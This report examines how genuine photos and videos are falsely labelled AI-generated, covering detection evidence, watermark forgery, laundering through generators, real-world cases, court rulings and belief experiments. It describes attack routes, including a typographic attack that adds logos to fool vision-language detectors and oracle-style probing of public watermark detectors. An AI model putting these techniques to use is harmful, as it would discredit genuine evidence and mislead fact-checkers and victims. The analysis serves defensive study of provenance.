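# Real media disguised as AI-generated, and whether provenance checks can withstand it

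## What it means to pass off real media as AI-made

Passing off real media as AI-made means leading people to believe that a genuine photo, video or sound recording was generated by AI. Suppose a bystander films a city official taking cash from a contractor. The official knows the video is genuine but can still call it a deepfake, a realistic AI fabrication of a person's words or actions. If enough people believe this claim, the video stops working as evidence. The official might also doctor a copy so that AI detection tools identify it as AI-generated.

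Both moves are meant to produce a *false synthetic attribution*, the judgement that real media (recorded from the world by a camera or microphone) is synthetic media (produced entirely by a generative model). Detection software also makes this mistake on its own, so someone who benefits from the error may not have caused it.

### The liar's dividend

The idea of passing off real media as AI-made is older than the current image generators. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) surveyed the harms they expected from the technology. Most of these come from convincing people that something fictional happened, but they set one apart as different in kind because it comes from denying something real. They called it the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, which is possible only because convincing fakes exist.

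They described two ways a liar can deny an accusation. The liar can produce an altered recording that seems to contradict it, which they thought risky because somebody may expose the fake. Or the liar can denounce the authentic recording. This takes no skill, and it becomes more plausible as the public learns about convincing fakes: the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". Politicians and criminal defendants have since tried denouncing authentic recordings.

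Looking more closely at a recording does little to settle whether it is real. In a web experiment reported in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures into real and AI-generated, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and repeated attempts helped little. Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, so the figure is not an average for AI images in general. Still, viewers who cannot tell a real portrait from a generated one have no good way to rebut a claim that the real one is fake.

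Chesney and Citron had spoken denials in mind. A liar who plants traces of AI generation also gains the support of an apparently neutral tool. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on watermark design for image generators, warns that someone who forges a provider's watermark can make an authentic photograph appear AI-generated and so enlarge the liar's dividend.

### Four kinds of technical evidence

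Four kinds of technical evidence can help assess the official's video. Each can give a positive or a negative result, and a negative result rarely shows the opposite of what a positive one shows.

A *classifier* is a trained model that scores how likely a file is to be AI-made from statistical traces in it. Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) built one in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* that takes 800 small patches from a picture, scores each one and averages the highest three quarters of the scores. A positive result means the file resembles the generated files in the training data, but it does not identify who made the file or how. A negative result means the classifier found no such resemblance, so the file could be a real photo or a picture from a generator that was missing from the training data.

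An *invisible watermark* is a hidden signal that an AI provider embeds in its outputs and that a matching detector reads. The most widespread is probably SynthID, which Google developed and OpenAI has adopted. Providers have not always agreed on what it means when a detector finds the signal. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that Google's models created or edited all or part of the file. An earlier OpenAI help page said that OpenAI's tools had generated the image and that errors were rare. The current page uses the wider phrase "generated by, or exported from", and the page for OpenAI's checker covers any file that its tools "processed". The wider wording matters because it includes real photos that somebody edited with an AI tool.

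A negative result from a provenance check is weak evidence that a file was not made with AI. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, treats it as an absence of evidence, because editing may have removed the signal or another company's model may have made the file. Google goes further, telling users that a negative result means Google's AI did not make or edit the file, but it acknowledges on the same page that repeated alteration can defeat the detector and that very small edits may carry no mark.

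The *sensor noise fingerprint*, also called PRNU (photo-response non-uniformity), is evidence that a camera took a picture. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light. The review *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) traces this pattern to manufacturing imperfections, which leave a unique and stable mark on every picture from that sensor. An examiner estimates the pattern from other photos by the same camera and looks for it in the disputed one. A match ties the picture to the camera. If there is no match, the picture may be synthetic, but a different camera may have taken it, or heavy processing may have destroyed the pattern.

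A *C2PA manifest* is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, which apps show to users as Content Credentials. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops the standard. A camera can write a manifest at capture and an AI service can write one at generation, so a manifest may help the official or the bystander. A positive result means that the signature comes from a trusted signer and that the file has not changed since it was signed. The statements in the record could still be false. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

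An examiner can learn almost nothing from a missing manifest, because most files never had one and editing, converting or sharing a file can strip it. An invalid manifest can point to tampering, but Google also lists innocent causes, such as a bug in the app that wrote it. Young and colleagues nonetheless consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against a claim that real media is fake. Such a signature helps the bystander only if the phone signed the video when it was filmed.

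### The familiar attack and the reverse one

In the familiar attack, someone makes a fake and tries to pass it off as real. *Counter-DECEIVR* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2026), a paper on explaining the verdicts of deepfake detectors, starts from this problem, as is usual. The faker has to remove traces of AI or avoid leaving them, whereas the official in the example wants to add them. Research on this reverse attack came later. In 2024, Mandelli and colleagues described their study as the first, to their knowledge, on detecting real pictures disguised as AI-made.

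According to Young and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers to attach disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. That phrase sets no standard for how hard it should be to add a disclosure to a file where it does not belong.

Product claims also focus on whether watermarks survive editing. When OpenAI announced its checking tool, it described watermarks that "resist most modifications". EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication, reports that Meta described its own watermark as designed to survive common edits. OpenAI's developer guide forbids repeated queries to reverse-engineer, remove or evade a watermark, but does not mention forgery. The press has tended to accept positive results without question. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available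 for all*, wrote that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file.

The usual measure of error, the false-positive rate, also misses this problem because it covers only ordinary photos. It is the share of ordinary real photos that a detector wrongly flags as AI-generated. A detector that flags one in a million of these can still wrongly flag a real photo that someone has prepared to trigger it.

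Making a watermark durable may also make it easier to forge. A detector that must recognise a mark after compression and resizing has to tolerate a damaged signal, so it may also accept an imperfect copy of the mark on a real photo. In the watermarks that Wang and colleagues study, the forger recovers the hidden signal only approximately, but the detector corrects errors, so it can still accept the copy.

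A fake has to get past every check a sceptic applies, but someone who wants to discredit a real video may need only one tool to flag it as AI-generated.

### What the attacker holds and can reach

The attacker has the file, which is more useful if nobody else has a copy. Chesney and Citron recount a 2018 case in which a doctored picture, passed off as real, showed Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. Fact-checkers could expose it quickly, partly because the genuine picture, of her tearing up a shooting target, was already in wide circulation. If the official's allies take the bystander's phone and hold the only copy, they can release a doctored version and delete the original, leaving nobody else able to compare the two.

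The attacker can also use a public detector. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* announces that the SynthID Detector, previously limited to testers, is now open to everyone. It opened on 7 October 2026 and detects marks in content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that Google bars bulk queries, and the Gemini app allows roughly ten image checks a day.

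Such limits guard against what security researchers call an oracle attack, in which the attacker submits many variants of a file and learns from the detector's answers. Young and colleagues wanted further safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before any watermark detector became public. A daily quota still lets an attacker test one finished file before posting it.

Anyone can get a watermarked sample by asking an image generator for a picture. The forger in Wang and colleagues' threat model needs only one such sample and a surrogate diffusion model (a generator that builds an image by gradually removing noise) to stand in for the provider's own. This forger knows how the watermark works but lacks the secret key and cannot query the detector, although a public checking portal would make such queries possible. However, the paper deals with *semantic watermarks*, which sit in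 the random noise from which a diffusion model builds an image. OpenAI describes SynthID as a pixel-level signal, so forging a semantic watermark does not by itself show that SynthID can be forged.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to forge a watermark, because the provider's own editing tool adds one. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) explains that Google Photos adds SynthID to pictures that users alter with its generative editing feature, except where the change is too small. Those pictures can be real photographs, so someone who reads the detection result carelessly will wrongly conclude that the whole image is AI-made, even though the watermark is authentic.

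### Two levels of success

Public doubt is easier to create. The official only needs voters or an editor to hesitate while the story is news, and a screenshot of a positive result may be enough. EBU Spotlight recommends detectors as an initial check that still needs to be followed by traditional verification. Young and colleagues advise showing the public only results that a valid signed record supports, and leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators.

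Some attackers don't want publicity. Mandelli and colleagues worry about people who disguise photographs of real abuse as AI output so that content moderators or investigators mistake the pictures for synthetic ones and become less vigilant. If this works, the person in the picture loses protection.

Defeating an expert who has the original is much harder. The expert can compare the two files and find AI traces in only one, look for the camera's noise pattern, and interview the person who filmed it. To succeed, the attacker has to make the original look synthetic too, or at least create doubt about which file came first.

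An expert without the original has less evidence and must rely on traces left by the doctoring, but these can be enough. Mandelli and colleagues trained another test that distinguishes real photos that have passed through a generative model from pictures a model made from scratch.

### Four routes to a false verdict

An attacker can take any of four routes, or combine them:

- **Bare assertion:** the attacker calls the recording AI-made and offers no technical support.
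- **A forged visible label:** the attacker adds to a copy the sort of logo or caption that an AI service puts on its output.
- **Laundering or light AI editing:** the attacker passes the real picture through a generative model, or has an AI tool change a small part of it, so that it keeps its content but gains the model's traces.
- **Watermark forgery:** the attacker causes a detector to find a provider's watermark in a file that the provider did not make.

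Anyone can simply claim that real media is AI-made, but this leaves the file unchanged, so sound evidence about the file can still refute the claim. A visible AI label is about as easy to add as to crop out. Young and colleagues caution that laws requiring visible labels may cause confusion once people forge them, especially if viewers then skip more reliable checks. Labels can also be used to target software. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes tests on vision-language models, which take images as input and respond in text. The researchers added Google's Gemini logo to images to try to get a verdict of "fake", and a Getty Images logo to try to get "real".

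Laundering changes the file. Mandelli and colleagues ran real photographs of faces through the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses and rebuilds pictures. The copies looked almost identical to the originals, but a classifier that had never trained on such copies judged the great majority synthetic. Strictly speaking, the classifier was right, because a model did output those pixels. The mistake is to conclude that the event shown was fabricated too.

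Young and colleagues describe a variant of what they class as "reversal" attacks, in which the original picture is left unaltered. The attacker uses a generative model to make a lookalike, runs it through a detector that correctly identifies it as synthetic, and cites that result as evidence against the real picture.

A forged watermark appears to come from the AI provider, which gives it an authority that a classifier score lacks. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition* reports that the university's researchers copied semantic watermarks onto real photos with almost no visible change, using a single watermarked image as the source.

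This report first covers reported cases, experiments on belief, and theory. It then takes each type of evidence in turn: classifiers, invisible watermarks, sensor noise, and signed records. After that, it covers tests of the tools in public use, because a method that works in the laboratory can still fail in the product people use.

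## Reported cases in public life and in court

People who want to dismiss a real recording usually just call it AI-made without offering evidence. Some cite an AI detector's mistaken result, while others circulate a doctored copy or publish forensic-looking images that prove nothing. The reported cases come mostly from wars, protests and elections, and a few come from American courts.

### Claims without technical support

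Politicians have claimed that real media was AI-generated even when many people saw the events shown. In August 2024 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, wrote that his opponent Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at a rally in Detroit, although news agencies and people at the rally had photographed the crowd from many positions. In September 2025, as president, he said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although White House staff had already told reporters that it showed a contractor at work. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI.

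French President Emmanuel Macron's remarks in October 2026 are harder to classify. Protests over living costs had turned into rioting and looting, and Trump and others blamed Muslim migrants. Macron replied that there had been "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". He did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

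Macron had some basis for the remark. AI-generated pictures of an attack on an elderly couple had circulated as evidence of the violence, and one post passed three million views, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). The Paris prosecutor's office had no information to support the alleged assault. But genuine footage of the riots also drew millions of views. Popular AI's *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (2026) warns that an unspecified allegation can cast doubt on much more than the images an official has in mind, and says officials should name the clip and give a method that others can repeat. Nothing shows that Macron was dismissing a real recording, so his remarks don't count as a confirmed case.

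The largest concentration of cases comes from Iran, where security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. Global Voices' *Iran’s internet blackout as media event* (2026) reports that defenders of the government called videos of the crackdown "fake", "old" or AI-generated, although forensic analysts, hospital records and geolocated footage had confirmed mass casualties. The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran* describes photos and videos from the country as "riddled with accusations of AI manipulation and fakery".

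The accusers could point to actual fakes. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had found seven AI-generated videos of the protests with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them.

People inside Iran had little evidence to counter claims that their images were fake. In *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (2026), Mahsa Alimardani describes receiving photographs of blood on pavements in the city of Shiraz. She works on technology and human rights at WITNESS, an organisation that defends audiovisual evidence of abuses. The pictures showed only the ground because the photographers could not risk holding a phone any higher. Alimardani reports that guards at checkpoints searched phones and arrested people who had protest footage.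 Such pictures are easy to call fake and hard to defend because they contain almost nothing that an investigator could match against other images of the place.

Alimardani also describes officials using the tactic. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, shared an AI-generated video that purported to show guards moving political prisoners to a Revolutionary Guard base. Iran's judiciary correctly identified the video as fabricated, then used it to dismiss documentation of prison abuses in general. This closely matches the liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron predicted, except that the officials did not need to call any particular genuine recording fake.

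Within weeks, Iran's government faced the same kind of accusation. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, and Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, most of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Later verification confirmed that it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts the case and argues that a government's record of lying makes this kind of dismissal easier, because audiences already expect deception from the source.

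The tactic also affects private people. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced within Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot trace the accusation to garbled English embroidered on his blanket, a common feature of cheap textiles that his accusers took for a typical AI error. Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* reports that the accusations continued no matter how much proof he posted. His accusers may have been sincere, as many of them believed that scammers had invented him to collect donations.

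Most of the accusers in these cases, sincere or not, were bystanders or partisans. Fewer were politicians or officials with something to hide, the kind of accuser Chesney and Citron had in mind. Such people may not have to say anything if enough strangers will issue the denial for them.

Distrust of a source can also lead people to misjudge a file. In May 2025 a video from an aid site in Gaza showed people queuing and cheering for food from the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a body backed by the United States and Israel. Social media users called it AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, found no signs of AI generation. Alimardani and Rigot consider the footage genuine but its framing deceptive, because it served as propaganda for an operation at which Palestinians had died. Confirming that the file was real would not have settled the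 viewers' underlying dispute.

### A detector that gets it wrong

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, Israeli government accounts posted a photograph of what they described as the burnt body of a baby, and the American commentator Ben Shapiro shared it. Jackson Hinkle, an influencer with more than half a million followers, then posted a screenshot from AI or Not, a free online classifier, which had labelled the picture AI-generated. The post drew more than 21 million views before it came down, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023).

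The reporter for 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* ran the photograph through the same tool as Hinkle and got the same result. But four other detectors classified it as real, and so did Farid's classifiers. Farid also examined the picture by eye. The edges of a table leg and a screw were straight, whereas generators of the time tended to bend such edges, and the shadows of a man's fingers, a sheet and what looked like a gurney were all consistent with a single light source above. He would not say what the photograph showed, and thought a coroner would have to answer that.

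The maker of AI or Not later called the tool's result "inconclusive" because compression and the blurring of identifying details had altered the image. The company also refined the detector, and when the German broadcaster DW tested the photograph for its *Fact check* (2023), AI or Not no longer classified it as AI-generated and instead warned of poor image quality. By then, the screenshot had already spread. 404 Media noted that the same tool had judged two other pictures in the same Israeli post to be real.

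There is no evidence that anyone prepared the photograph to fool the detector. Somebody had obscured part of the image to protect the dead, and a platform had compressed it. This ordinary handling was enough to mislead the detector, and Hinkle and others only had to find the result and publish it.

In March 2026, a rumour spread that an Iranian strike had killed or wounded Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and that Israel was using an AI double to hide it. People cited a clip in which he seemed to have six fingers, a well-known fault of older image generators, and one post on X making this claim drew nearly five million views. The clip was genuine, as Chopra (2026) reported in *What's real anymore?*.

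Netanyahu answered by posting a video of himself drinking coffee in a café. Viewers went through it frame by frame and, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, pointed to a coffee level that never changed, a pocket that seemed to jump, and stains that vanished across what was plainly a cut between two shots. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies open-source material, told BOOM that people who learned that the six fingers were an error moved on to the next supposed flaw. In a further video, a ring seemed to disappear from his finger. The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) reports that X's chatbot Grok called footage AI-generated and then partly reversed itself.

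Users also uploaded the café clip to Hive, a commercial detector, and posted the result, which rated the clip "likely to be AI-Generated" with a probability of 96.9%. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a NewsGuard investigation, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report that comparison with other pictures and videos of the café confirmed the clip was authentic. They think someone had applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background, and that this triggered the detector. Hive did not reply to their questions, so this explanation is probable but unconfirmed.

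If they are right, the classifier may have detected a real trace of processing, which people then took as evidence about the man. Hive wrongly flagged none of the 15 genuine war photographs in NewsGuard's audit, so it was not unusually prone to false alarms.

### Forensic pictures that prove nothing

Other people can check a detector's result by running the file again. Some accusers avoid this check by publishing images that only look like forensic results. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines two cases from March 2026.

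The first case concerns photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. He worked for a state-affiliated Iranian news agency, and The Guardian and The Telegraph published the pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the photos were very likely AI-generated.

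A real forensic heatmap colours the areas of a picture where an analysis finds irregularities. Nikos Sarris, a researcher in media verification, found that the maps in this case highlighted no meaningful flaws. He added that detectors of AI-generated images typically assess the whole picture, while maps of local damage suit older kinds of editing, such as pasting or filling in a region. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origin of content, thought the maps were themselves AI-generated. Their legend was labelled "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

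Kouchari posted the unedited photographs beside the published versions. Both showed the same three people in the same positions, but he had heavily processed the published versions, and some modern filters include AI enhancement. In his caption he predicted that even raw files would not persuade his accusers. The post got 615 likes before he deleted it.

Better evidence came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. Forging two consistent sets of photographs is much harder than forging one, and Vakili's were available through a commercial picture library during the dispute.

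In the second case, the accusers used a genuine technique on the wrong file. On 9 March The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement of a new Supreme Leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute declared it fabricated and posted an error level analysis in a thread that drew more than 600,000 views. In error level analysis, an examiner saves a JPEG again and maps how much each area changes, because a pasted-in area may have a different compression history from its surroundings. The institute analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons and borders still in the frame. The map therefore reflected the screenshot's compression and was not useful evidence about the original photograph.

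The account also posted a "normal map", which is used in 3D graphics to simulate how light falls on a surface. Applied to a flat photograph, it converts changes in brightness into colours. The journalist Craig Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay". The Times replied that the analysis "misrepresents standard image compression behavior", but anlen and Alimardani report that the accusation had by then taken hold among Iranians abroad.

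These images are hard to classify among the routes to a false verdict. The accuser leaves the file unaltered, as with a bare claim, but makes the accusation look like the result of a test. Rebutting them can require explaining JPEG compression to people who have already seen the colourful image.

### Doctored copies and added labels

In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Others then circulated the altered version as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims are AI-generated. Hagin traced it back to the real photograph, but Alimardani and Rigot note that the doctored copy kept circulating. This is the clearest confirmed example of a planted trace. Anyone can spot the flaw without software, and it would lead a sensible viewer to the wrong conclusion about a real patient. Nobody has identified who made the image, so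 the motive is inferred from how people used it.

A fake picture of a puppy, made from the burnt-body photograph, circulated alongside the detector screenshot. People presented it as the original from which Israel had faked the photograph. An X Community Note, a correction that users write and rate, described the puppy picture as the fake. The note is dated 15 October 2023 and preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023). The entertainment site MEAWW reported that one X user claimed to have made the puppy picture in five seconds, but this is weak evidence for who made the version that spread.

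Here the forger did not need to alter the real photograph, only to supply a fake image as its supposed source, much like the synthetic lookalike that Young and colleagues describe. Crowdsourced checking was also unreliable. Poynter (2023) reports that another Community Note wrongly called a graphic image from the war AI-generated, and that the note later disappeared.

Labels are even easier to add. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, its videos carried a visible Sora logo. By 11 October, according to Roboin Blog (2025), people had released tools that removed the logo and others that added it to ordinary videos. The blog warned that the second type could make genuine videos pass as fakes, but it did not name any real recording that someone had discredited this way.

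Light AI editing has done similar damage, sometimes probably by accident. In April 2026 Trump shared a collage of eight Iranian women with a claim that Iran was preparing to hang them all, and appealed to Iran not to harm them. Alimardani found that the photographs were real but someone had retouched them, apparently with AI, adding black backgrounds and smoothing the faces. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news". The judiciary was right that most of the women did not face imminent execution, although a court had sentenced one of them, Bita Hemmati, to death.

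The judiciary's statement disputed the claim about executions and did not depend on the retouching. Iran's embassy in South Africa made the link to AI by posting images of eight fully AI-generated women, with a caption asking for Trump's help and thanking ChatGPT. Anyone who had noticed the smoothed faces in the first collage could now assume that those women were invented too. Alimardani expects more cases like this, because ordinary photo software now includes AI retouching and more and more authentic pictures carry some trace of it.

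### How often investigators meet the tactic

The best available count comes from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS set up in 2023 to connect journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with media forensics experts (Tech Policy Press, *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*). Its cases come from many countries. WITNESS (2026) lists Ghana, India, Georgia, Bolivia, Mexico, the Philippines, Indonesia and the United States among the places where it has supported responses during elections.

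WITNESS found that about a third of the cases the Force has analysed involved authentic media falsely labelled AI-generated. These cases are not a representative sample, because people send the Force recordings that are already disputed and important enough to justify expert time. The Force does not receive clips that everyone accepts, or crude fakes that a local fact-checker can quickly identify. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the proportion of all AI accusations that are false, and it is even less reliable as an estimate of the proportion of real recordings that are called AI-generated.

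The fraction is also based on small totals, at least for the early period. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, reported that about 40 experts took part in the pilot, which looked at dozens of suspicious clips and selected six high-impact cases for deeper investigation. WITNESS acknowledges that experts could not reach a conclusion about a leaked conversation between prominent Nigerian figures. In a case like that, the speakers can keep denying the recording whether or not it is genuine.

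The balance between AI fakes and false accusations of fakery has probably shifted since 2023. In October of that year, The New York Times reported that researchers had found relatively few AI fakes of the Gaza war, and that footage suspected of being AI-generated but showing no sign of it was getting far more attention. One example was footage of a bombed hospital's director giving a news conference, which several people had filmed from different angles. By the Iran war of 2026, fact-checkers were describing an unprecedented volume of AI-generated material. People now have better grounds than in 2023 to suspect that a war video is AI-generated, which makes false accusations against real videos more believable.

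### Claims of fakery in American courts

Lawyers call the argument that a recording might be AI-made the "deepfake defence", and it failed in the best-known American cases. In *Ctrl Alt Deceit*, a talk to digital forensics practitioners, MacDermott (2026) observed that the defence adds a level of scrutiny to the analysis of files.

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California while running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In *Huang v. Tesla*, his family wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about his recorded public statements on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, arguing that Musk, like many famous people, was the subject of many deepfakes. They produced no evidence that anyone had faked these recordings, some of which came from public events with an audience.

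Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected the argument in a tentative ruling in April 2023. She objected that it would let Musk and other well-known people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility by saying the recording might be a deepfake. She ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours about whether he had made the statements. Tesla settled the case in April 2024, just before the trial.

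Lawyers for two men charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 made similar arguments. Guy Reffitt, the first to go to trial, faced charges that included bringing a handgun to the Capitol. His lawyer suggested that some of the evidence might be AI-generated. Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded him talking about the day, testified for the prosecution, and the jury convicted Reffitt in March 2022. Joshua Doolin's lawyers also raised the possibility of deepfakes when they objected to video from the internet, and the court convicted him as well. In Reffitt's case, the prosecution had witnesses to the events, so the jury did not have to rely on any single file.

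Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a recording in federal court needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party claims. Testimony from the person who filmed it can be enough. The party can also rely on distinctive details and surrounding circumstances, or on evidence that a system such as a security camera produces accurate recordings. The judge decides whether the evidence meets this standard, and the jury then decides whether to believe it.

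An unsupported claim that a recording is fake therefore rarely keeps it out of evidence. The opponent can still make the argument to the jury, and it can help the defence in a criminal trial, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The rule works well for the bystander who filmed the official taking cash, if the bystander is alive, willing to testify and still has the phone. It helps much less with an anonymous clip from a place like Shiraz, where the person who filmed it would risk arrest by coming forward.

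Judges and scholars have proposed two changes that bear on this. A draft Rule 901(c) deals directly with suspected deepfakes and works in two steps:

1. The party that challenges a recording must first produce enough evidence to support a finding that someone fabricated it, in whole or in part, with generative AI.
2. If the challenger manages this, the party offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the present one.

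The first step would stop arguments like Tesla's, which relied only on Musk's fame, but it might be less effective against planted signs of AI generation. A lawyer could offer a detector's score, or the third leg in a doctored copy, as evidence of fabrication, which would shift the heavier burden to the person with the real recording. How often that would work depends on how critically judges treat such evidence.

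Proposed Rule 707 covers output that everyone agrees is machine-generated. If a party offers such output without an expert witness, and its conclusion would normally require one, the output would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony: sufficient data, sound methods and proper application of those methods to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule does not specifically address deepfakes, but an AI detector's verdict on a disputed video seems a natural candidate for it. A party relying on a screenshot like those that circulated on X about Netanyahu would then have to show that the detector's result was reliable.

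Neither proposal is in force as of December 2026. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence decided in May 2025 to hold Rule 901(c) in reserve, since courts had seen few disputes over deepfakes and seemed able to handle them under the existing rules. The judiciary published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. Under the usual timetable, which includes review by the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court and a waiting period for Congress, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

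### Forged watermarks and the cases nobody sees

As far as is known, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone discrediting a real recording by forging an invisible watermark. The confirmed planted traces are visible, such as an extra leg. The Sora tools add a visible logo, and copying that logo onto a video does not copy a hidden signal. The disputes over detectors involve classifiers, and their most likely causes are compression and light editing.

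The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. A fact-checker would mistake a successfully forged watermark for a genuine one and record the real photograph as AI-generated. The opportunity is also recent, because Google opened its full SynthID Detector to the public only in October 2026, and a false reading is more useful to an attacker once anyone can reproduce it.

Every count of these cases is skewed towards those that investigators could check against other evidence. They cleared the Tehran photographs because a second photographer had been standing nearby, and the café video because other pictures of the café existed. Hagin could expose the third leg because he found the original. When a recording exists in only one copy and comes from a witness who cannot speak, investigators have nothing to compare it with. Reported cases therefore lean towards famous people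 and heavily photographed events, and they probably underrepresent the victims whom a false verdict would hurt most.

The reported cases also cannot show how often the tactic works. Reporters count views, but 21 million views of a false claim include people who laughed at it or shared it to correct it, as well as people who believed it. The court cases did end in a verdict or a ruling, and the deepfake argument lost each time, but lawyers tend to write about the striking failures. There is no record of jurors who privately doubted a genuine video or editors who quietly dropped one.

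## Experiments on what people believe when a recording is called AI-made

Experimenters can test whether a claim of fakery changes minds by showing everyone the same genuine recording, telling a randomly chosen group that it is fake, and comparing the answers. Few have done so. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, knew of only one earlier series of studies on whether this kind of lie benefits the liar.

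### Politicians who deny a real scandal

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno surveyed 15,287 American adults in five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, and published the results in the *American Political Science Review* in 2025. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most participants read about the scandal. In two of the experiments, some participants watched the video and others read a transcript of it.

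The researchers then showed participants one of two replies they had written in the politician's name. In one, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. The researchers modelled this reply on remarks such as one by Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying that people can forge anything these days. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents for the story. A control group saw no reply.

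Both replies raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text. Across the four experiments that used this control group, the first reply raised support by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) and the second by 0.21. Political psychologists call 0.2 a medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw either reply.

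Video was much harder to deny. In February 2021, neither reply raised support for the politician when the scandal was on video. The researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022 with 4,432 people. This time the reply that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the appeal to uncertainty still did not.

The comparison between text and video is imperfect because the politician only had to deny that a text story was true, but had to allege that a video was a deepfake. That is a bolder claim and may have sounded less likely for that reason.

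The third experiment tested whether calling a scandal fake works better than other responses. It did better than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over a plain denial was small enough to be chance. Some of the apparent liar's dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denial, which politicians had long before deepfakes.

In the second experiment, the gain was small, and a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated it. This is less reassuring when a watermark has been forged, because the forgery could mislead the fact-checker too.

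### Doubt and loyalty

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno proposed two mechanisms behind the liar's dividend. In *informational uncertainty*, people who want to know the truth conclude that they can't, so they hold the scandal against the politician less. In *oppositional rallying*, supporters want a reason to keep supporting the politician, and an accusation against the other side gives them one. If this is right, the appeal to uncertainty should work best on independents, and the attack on opponents should work best on the politician's own party.

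The experiments show that both messages work on a broad public, but not that each works for the reason proposed. The attack on opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people of the politician's party, but also by 0.17 among people of the rival party. Independents were no more receptive to the appeal to uncertainty than the politician's own side.

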